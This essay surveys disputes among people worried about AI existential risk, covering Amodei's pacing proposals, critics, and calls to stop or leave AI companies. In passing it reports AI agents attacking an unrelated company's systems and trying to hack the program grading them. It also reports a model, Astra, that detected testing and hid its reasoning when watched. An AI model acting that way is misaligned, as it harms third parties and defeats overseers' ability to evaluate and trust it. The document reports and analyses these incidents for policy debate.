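# Divisions among people who fear an AI catastrophe, and how far to believe AI companies that say they share the fear

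## What the worried agree on, and how they came to divide

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or leaves people permanently without control over their future. Many researchers and company executives take this risk seriously but disagree sharply about what to do. Some run frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Others want those companies to stop. Still others want a worldwide halt, but do not want the more careful companies to drop out before it happens.

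The fear starts with alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, since its owner can switch it off and retrain it. That may not work with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, because a system that can out-plan its overseers may be able to stop them from correcting it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help, would leave less time to notice the problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the company's board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and then "most people could die".

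A "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the technology, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a much wider range, from effectively zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

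These are personal judgements about different events. Extinction within ten years is a much narrower outcome than things going very badly. McLean (2024) interviewed experts about "existential catastrophe" for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and most took the term in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without anyone dying. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, imagined AI systems running the world economy while humans keep Australia as a kind of wildlife preserve. Someone who gives a 25 percent chance to outcomes of that sort may not disagree with someone who gives a 10 percent chance to extinction.

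The difference between the worried and other AI researchers is easier to describe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as something closer to an agent, likely to develop drives of its own. Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Those in industry averaged 3.57 and the safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers disagreed even more strongly (1.29) that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

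Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Three quarters of the safety researchers who answered chose "Eventually, but not soon", compared with 42 percent of the whole sample. So most of them would welcome slower development but don't want to give up the technology. However, only ten safety researchers took part, and most of them came through Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the result is only weak evidence about the wider community.

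### How the worried came to build it

The people on the various sides often come from the same circles. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces two lineages. One runs through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, where his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone is one of the most popular posts ever. The other runs through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

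Concern about safety was also one reason the companies were founded. McLean recounts that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is on record as largely motivated by AI safety. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a primary reason for starting it, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it was not safety-conscious enough. Each time, it made some sense to think that if someone was going to build this technology, it should be someone who was frightened of it, but each new company also added a competitor. Anthropic's later theory of a "race to the top", in which a careful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices, is a more ambitious version of the same reasoning.

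In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who sympathised with the worried, asked his readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community". Exxon would handle capabilities, Greenpeace would handle safety, and they would all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that. He thought the arrangement was odd and needed explaining, and his explanation was largely about what would happen if it broke up. He argued that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt those whose leaders could feel ashamed, and would give the lead to companies that cared less. The companies also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models. Alexander came to think the case for turning against them was weak, though he also could not find anyone with a convincing plan for what came next.

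Filan made nearly the same comparison when he spoke to McLean. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

### Three public statements

Between 2023 and 2025 the worried put their names to three short documents, and the lists of signatories show the arrangement coming apart.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first, an open letter, in March 2023. It asked AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. More than 1,000 people signed at the start. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* lists Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI professor Stuart Russell and some DeepMind engineers. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft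 did not sign, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that week. The early list needs some care, since the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters or opponents had added false names before it tightened its checks.

The letter split AI's critics as well as the industry. Semafor noted that the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought it drew attention away from present dangers to speculative ones. No company paused, but six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public.

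Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a document that the company leaders could sign. *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts took the severe risks seriously. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google were among them, but the organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that Meta was "notably" missing.

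The sentence asked little of its signatories. A "global priority" is compatible with banning advanced AI, and also with building it as fast as possible while spending more on safety. An executive could sign and start a larger training run the same day without contradicting the sentence. The signatures do show that the heads of three leading companies had publicly acknowledged the danger by May 2023, so none of them can now claim to think it absurd.

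The third document removed that latitude by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The institute's announcement lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, offered the statement to the chief executive of every American frontier company, but none signed,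 according to his *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025).

Hinton and Amodei both signed the extinction statement. Amodei's published estimate of disaster is, if anything, higher than Hinton's, though he attaches it to a vaguer event. Yet of the two, only Hinton signed the call for a prohibition. A person's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to what they want done, which also depends on what they expect to happen if they, or their company, hold back.

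Even the signatories disagree about what they signed. In the institute's announcement, Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a simple demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text allows both readings, because a ban with conditions for lifting it is also a safety requirement, and its severity depends on whether anyone can meet those conditions. The institute's use of polling also deserves some caution. Tegmark said in the announcement that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the nearest figure Hardin reports is that 5 percent support the status quo of unregulated development. Plenty of people could reject that status quo and still want their country to win the race. The more relevant figure is the reported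 64 percent who want superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

### Two camps, or three positions

Tegmark concluded from who had signed what that the AI safety community has split into two camps. He says Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, a lack of regulation or China, and that their own company or country had better get there first. Camp B believes nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable, or would end in tyranny or extinction. Tegmark adds, without offering data, that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines.

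In the replies to the post, one commenter complained that Tegmark had left out the commenter's own view, which was to push hard for global coordination, prepare for the case where it fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. An OpenAI employee supported thoughtful regulation but would not sign, saying that nobody agrees where superintelligence begins or how work on it differs from AI development in general. The employee also feared that a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy. A third person liked the condition about scientific consensus but distrusted the one about public buy-in. None of the three argued that the race is inevitable and that their side should win it.

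A missing signature doesn't always reflect a person's beliefs either. Tegmark mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared professional consequences. The OpenAI employee replied that colleagues had nothing to fear, and knew of no one who had suffered for backing an earlier California safety bill.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a longer reply by a self-described alignment pessimist, recasts the division as one between two projects. Plan 1 is to get international coordination to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible even if the race continues. Someone can favor one plan and still be glad that others are working on the other, so asking people to pick a side may harden a disagreement that need not be hostile. The author also suspects that some people working on Plan 2 are really after status and have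 talked themselves into believing in it, but offers only a personal impression as evidence.

Tegmark's view has some merit. A commenter defending the post argued that the old alliance had lumped together people with opposite aims, and that politeness was hiding this. Another commenter, under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, pointed out that the plans can compete directly, because anyone who has given up on stopping the race and trusts their own side's approach to alignment has a reason to go faster. But two camps are still too few. Tegmark divides people by whether they would sign a prohibition, which groups those who would gladly join a mutual pause (where each party halts on condition that the others do too) with those who would not.

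Three positions describe the dispute better. Some people think careful developers should build advanced AI and stay at the front of the field. Others think the companies should stop unilaterally and their employees should leave. A third group thinks the right goal is a worldwide pause, but that careful companies should keep building until there is one. The first and third positions can look identical from outside, since in both cases the company keeps training models. People who hold them differ in how hard they work for a pause and whether they would accept one if it were offered.

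### How opinion is spread

The most detailed evidence of opinion within the field is from 2024 and comes from interviews rather than a poll. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for seniority and variety of opinion and background, and partly because they were easy to find. McLean asked them how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the field had made.

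Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven stressed regulation, while two were unenthusiastic about it. Three favoured slowing AI development in some way, but three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and only one spoke in favour of it. A person can want slower progress without wanting a pause. Alex Turner, for example, would have preferred a world where AI naturally moved more slowly, but he opposed pause proposals because he saw them as a panicked response to baseless threat models.

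Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Jamie Bernardi leaned towards thinking OpenAI's existence was good, because the release of ChatGPT had got policymakers' attention. Three interviewees complained that the safety community was too cosy with the companies. Many safety researchers work at these companies, which gives them a reason to want their employer to win, and contracts restrict what some can say about an employer even after they leave.

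The interviews did not all cover the same ground, and McLean counted only those who raised a point, so the other twelve did not necessarily approve of the companies. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was available, so the study probably understates support for stopping. The most recent interview took place in February 2024, well before the leaps in autonomy and hacking ability that Axios says transformed the debate within the past year.

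## The case for building advanced AI carefully at the front of the field

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress while defending Anthropic's decision to build the technology at all. He returned to that defence in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Together the essays rest on four claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever the careful developers do.
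2. The size of the risk depends on how people build it.
3. A careful builder lowers the total risk, including the risk from other companies' models.
4. Its influence on those companies is greatest at the frontier.

Careful developers could leave powerful AI unbuilt if nobody else were going to build it. Amodei argued in September that abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. He had made the same argument in an essay that January. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained at the time, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei was saying "flat out that others will go ahead regardless". Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also points out that the company now asking everyone to slow down is winning the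 race.

In its weak form, the claim is that development would continue if one company dropped out. That is hard to dispute when several rivals are close behind, and a single company deciding whether to take part needs only this form. The strong form is that governments couldn't stop development either. Karpf objects to the strong form, which a company may help to make true by repeating it to lawmakers.

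Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on developers' choices, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes of the risks, "we can make them very small".

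The claim that care can make the risk "very small" is much stronger than the claim that care makes some difference, which is hard to deny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the stronger claim the operational excellence theory of alignment, on which competent work and moderate caution are enough, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's 2025 reconstruction of Anthropic's thinking, puts first among the company's beliefs that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard.

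The case for taking part doesn't strictly need this optimism. If careful work could only cut the chance of catastrophe from, say, 60 percent to 50, a careful company might still be right to exist. But at those odds even an unpromising attempt at a mutual pause would look better than carrying on, so the optimism matters mostly to the case against stopping.

### How the race to the top is meant to work

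Anthropic trains only some of the world's frontier models, so much of the benefit has to come from changing what its rivals do. Of the ways this can happen, Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to order the rivals to change.

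Published methods are a more direct route, because once Anthropic describes a way of shaping a model's behaviour or preventing its misuse, other companies can adopt it. Regulation is another route. Detailed public reports on risk should improve society's oversight, and a company that already follows a practice shows that others could too. The September essay is an attempt to use this route. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators (outside examiners with access close to an employee's) and called on governments to require the same of every frontier company.

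The same day, Altman promised to match the commitment, according to The Indian Express. The race to the top seems to have worked here, at least in producing promises. But Altman also said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been ready to agree anyway.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but sees that it could mislead rival companies. A candidate who wants to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic will praise one of its practices, and a rival may then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A more serious limit is that recruits can only reward practices they can see and like. A company will find it harder to attract recruits by holding back a profitable model for a year, which may also reduce the value of the shares it offers them.

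Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In it, Amodei says that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he has learned this repeatedly. The 2025 reconstruction adds the political reason that a frontier company reliably gets "a seat at the table". Amodei also has a scientific reason. He thinks that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria, whereas current models offer endless insight into what goes wrong. A company without a frontier model would depend on someone else's for that work.

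The November essay concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Following includes training on the outputs of American models, using efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and espionage. On these figures, having someone to follow has roughly halved the gap. The estimate covers the whole American industry, so Anthropic's share is unclear. But it suggests that a careful company can change the pace of the race by joining it. Others might well build the technology without it, though perhaps not as soon.

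Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic has sometimes been less measured. Calvin complained, among other things, that the company had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on superintelligence. Amodei accepted in October that the company could have handled this better.

### Slowing down without stopping

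If leading the field makes every company move faster, a careful leader has some reason to slow down. Since September, Amodei has said that the whole industry must do so. Two things changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

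He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have. His plan starts with these evaluators, who would be embedded in the companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

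In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. These are good reasons against a unilateral stop, if one accepts them, but weak ones against a mutual pause. If China halted too, it would not build AI first. The benefits would still come, though later. Amodei takes that delay seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. And if companies can build AI safely now, they can presumably build it safely after a pause.

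So the argument depends mostly on the word "infeasible", and Amodei's plan is less categorical than that word suggests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his proposals for coordination with China as having four levels, the highest of which is a full pause. The same article describes a tension in asking America to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls and tighter security. Lifland would reverse the order by having American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

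### Altman's version

Altman's account of pacing also does not extend to stopping. In posts quoted by The Indian Express, he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace and on outside evaluators, but said companies need not wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Amodei had argued that some kinds of coordination would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Altman hoped instead that other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches, propose their own, and arrive at shared standards for misalignment and monitoring.

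Amodei wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which they can hardly do without legal protection. Altman's proposal is easier to begin and less demanding, because each company can start on his standards alone, and one that met them quickly might not have to slow down much.

In November OpenAI went further and proposed a way to measure speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that it published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and suggested using this for pacing. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts. The New Indian Express had objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that a limit on self-improvement needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Perplexity is at least a candidate, though it would miss improvements from later stages of training.

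Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI could argue that keeping a safeguard its rivals ignore would lose it customers and do little for overall safety. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard, which is close to the reverse of a race to the top.

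### Support from outside management

Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, is friendlier to the company than most critics but less friendly than Amodei. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, imagines the seven founders in a tent at a desert festival in September 2020. They have built GPT-3, they can see where larger models will lead, and they don't trust Sam Altman, who is in charge. They decide to start a company because "there is nobody else who can". The invented scene adds a point that Amodei's essays leave out, that the argument works if the founders were more trustworthy than the people who would otherwise lead, even if they weren't trustworthy by some absolute standard.

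Vendrov also thinks that Anthropic has made serious sacrifices and that many people there sincerely pursue the good. But he says the organisation accumulates power as long as this doesn't make it look bad, to others or to itself. He considers, but doesn't believe, the defence that good may only survive by seeking power while staying somewhat better than its rivals, since anything less ambitious becomes irrelevant. In his view, good means helping some specific thing to flourish, and without that, moral superiority becomes a cover for taking power from others.

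*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, offers six defences of the company before attacking it. Two are close to Amodei's own case: that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in "prosaic" ways, meaning roughly the kinds of misbehaviour seen in today's systems. If so, it matters which company leads now, though good behaviour in present models is limited evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

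The other three defences go beyond anything in Amodei's public argument. The first is that lasting safety from existential risk is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic has one of the very few fully worked-out plans for it. The second is that the strategy might be optimal if misalignment risk is negligible, though most people who fear a catastrophe dispute that it is. The third is that people today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power. Amodei could not easily adopt this third defence, because he wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI. It also supports Anthropic winning the race, whereas the race to the top only requires Anthropic to be influential.

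### Two races at once

Mowshowitz's main objection to the strategy is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, which pushes its rivals to do both. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are nearly good enough might accept faster AI development in exchange for better safety. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so he expects faster development with safety measures that won't be sufficient. He adds that, on Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place.

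Amodei replies that the race to the top is meant to show rivals that responsible practices are workable, not to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. Commercial competition would exist anyway, and he says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The New York Times journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, describes more of a rush. She writes that the company will spend the money from its stock-market listing on computing power "to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". Amodei himself, in a passage of the November essay that Lifland quotes, calls it dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

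The point about second place is harder to answer. A company that drops back loses some influence over its rivals but also speeds them up less, so the right position depends on whether the influence or the acceleration shrinks faster. Amodei plainly thinks the influence is worth the acceleration. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting and competing, and he has given no estimate of the acceleration. His October remark was about being at the frontier, which a company can be without leading, so it supports keeping up with the best models much more than trying to beat them.

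Nate Soares, writing under his LessWrong name, So8res (2026), concedes rather more to Anthropic in a related objection, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. On that view, Anthropic owes the world Amodei's pacing proposals in return for building at all, and it is fair to ask whether they are the most it could do.

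### Winning, then spending the lead

CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that the race to the top isn't its real strategy. On this reading, Anthropic will then pause and "burn" its lead, using the time before rivals catch up for alignment research. After that, it will finish the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast recursive self-improvement, and gamble on a pivotal act, LessWrong jargon for a single decisive action such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI.

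When Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing, he also denies this, and his warning about AI that builds its successors unaided is hard to reconcile with the final stage. Mowshowitz instead tells critics who claim to have found Anthropic's secret plan that "The Plan is No Plan". Calvin's complaints about the company include deals for $500 billion worth of computing and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business that predates his call for pacing. This conduct doesn't settle the matter, because a company with CA23's plan would buy the same computers as a company with no plan.

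The practical objection matters whichever reading is right. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use up. Amodei claims that Anthropic led by several months in early 2026, when it limited access to its Mythos models, and that it probably gave up a significant part of that lead by limiting access. Even several months would be much less than the extra year or two he hopes to spend on alignment, and Lifland thinks the work needs many years. If either estimate of the time needed is roughly right, no company can get far enough ahead to solve alignment alone.

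A company that can't gain enough time by leading might gain it by agreeing with its rivals to slow down. Competition from China would limit how long American companies could slow down together, since ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at only 6 to 7 months. ChinaTalk argues that they would lose less of this lead than people expect, because Chinese companies would have less American progress to follow. But the company would have to persuade competitors and governments to agree, and a better model would help with that only indirectly.

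### "We would stop"

Amodei believes safe AI is possible, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise is important but hard to derive from the rest of his argument. If others will build AI anyway and a careful builder lowers the risk, then bad news about alignment looks like a reason for the careful builder to stay. The promise makes sense only if a company should refuse to take part above some level of danger, even when its absence makes things slightly worse, and Amodei doesn't say what that level is.

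The wording also makes the promise unlikely to take effect. Amodei believes it is *possible* to build AI safely, and an accident does little to refute that, since people can always blame it on carelessness. The Hugging Face attack persuaded him that the industry must slow down, but he still held the belief in November. A useful test would have to specify something observable, such as a dangerous behaviour that survives a set number of attempts to remove it, and who judges the result.

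Such a test would naturally belong in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. According to Calvin, version 3 abandons the unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He says that a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both by saying that the company needs flexibility. His argument has some merit, since even Lifland, who wants much stronger limits, thinks the present science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. But if Calvin's account is right, Anthropic has no published test that would oblige it to stop unilaterally.

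Embedded evaluators could at least make the company's judgement more visible. The September essay proposes that they verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, but it doesn't propose letting them order a halt. Tech Trenches similarly complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's recent delay to a training run ends when the company decides it is ready.

OpenAI has already faced a version of this decision. Rodriguez recounts that it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Amodei's promise would allow Anthropic to make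 the same choice, because it applies only if the company comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, not if it is unsure.

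## The case for stopping, and for leaving the companies

People who want AI companies to stop tend to argue for several things at once. They may argue that governments should halt the race to superintelligence, that a company which believes in the danger should stop even if no others do, or that individuals shouldn't work at AI companies. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Someone might want an international ban and still think that one company's withdrawal would achieve nothing. Someone else might refuse to work at an AI company without expecting any government to intervene.

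### Who wants what

The best-known case for a government halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Their reasoning is that developers can't choose a modern AI's goals, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. A superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would take the resources people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it doesn't matter whether the builder is careful or well-meaning. They therefore want an international ban with controls on advanced chips, and one company's withdrawal would fall far short of that.

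Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. He added that the median researcher surveyed by the group AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. The survey's 2022 edition only partly supports him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the typical respondent gave 5 percent to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

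The AI researcher David Krueger also wants governments to act, and he told Canadian MPs they could start with computing power. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

PauseAI, an activist group, campaigns for a pause, which doesn't have to mean one company stopping alone. Holly Elmore, who founded its US branch, spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the demands of such protests as hedged, citing the demand that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does.

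Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, comes closest to holding all three views. He has said that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI models. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he told AFP in November that "Anthropic should refuse" to pursue recursive self-improvement. He was asking the company to give up one line of research whatever its rivals do, but not to stop altogether. Nolan writes that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead, but his appeal was to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which people can do without resigning.

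So none of these people is mainly demanding that a company stop alone. Scott Alexander and others object that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The best argument for it is a moral one that doesn't depend on what the rivals do.

### Building what might kill everyone

If a chemist believed that her experiment had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in her town, she would have no right to run it without their agreement, however valuable the result. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives similar odds that AI will kill everyone, and nobody has asked the world's population to accept that risk. On this argument, anyone who accepts such an estimate has no right to build the technology or help others build it.

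At least one company representative has accepted much of this in public. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI testified to the New York City Council in October 2026 that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said that developers should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. OpenAI had released Astra weeks earlier, despite its testers' doubts.

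The usual excuse for building AI despite fearing it is that someone else would build it anyway. Krueger told the MPs that this is one of the companies' reasons, but that they also want to make a lot of money, and some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He doesn't think the fear of catastrophe is a publicity stunt, since researchers were voicing it long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

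The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar excuse in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job in a laboratory that researches them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams denied that this obviously settles what George should do. He thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that a morality that only compares outcomes leaves this out.

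Even someone who compares only outcomes can doubt the excuse that others would build superintelligence anyway. They might build it later, as ChinaTalk's figures on how far China is behind suggest, and even a short delay is worth something if alignment researchers need time.

Giving the excuse also helps make it true. Staff at every frontier company can give it and point to the other companies as proof. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race remains irresponsible. Krueger thinks the executives would like someone to defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can. If he is right about the chips, the race they consider unstoppable continues partly because they have not pressed governments hard enough.

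However, the moral argument is harder to apply to a person who would make catastrophe less likely by taking part. The chemist's neighbours would object to her experiment, but if someone else were about to run a more dangerous version and she could make it safer, they would have a reason to want her in the laboratory. To use this defence, a company has to show that its presence lowers the risk. If it shows only that someone else would do the work anyway, it has shown at most that its presence makes no difference.

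### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it more transparent about safety. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. He took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety role, but said, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He announced his resignation on X on 8 September.

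Queally (2026) reproduces the thread, in which Coxon wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

He gave a different reason for why each company kept going. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). He argued that rushing alignment in this way would require extraordinary confidence that no better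 course existed. He thought one might exist, because the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down.

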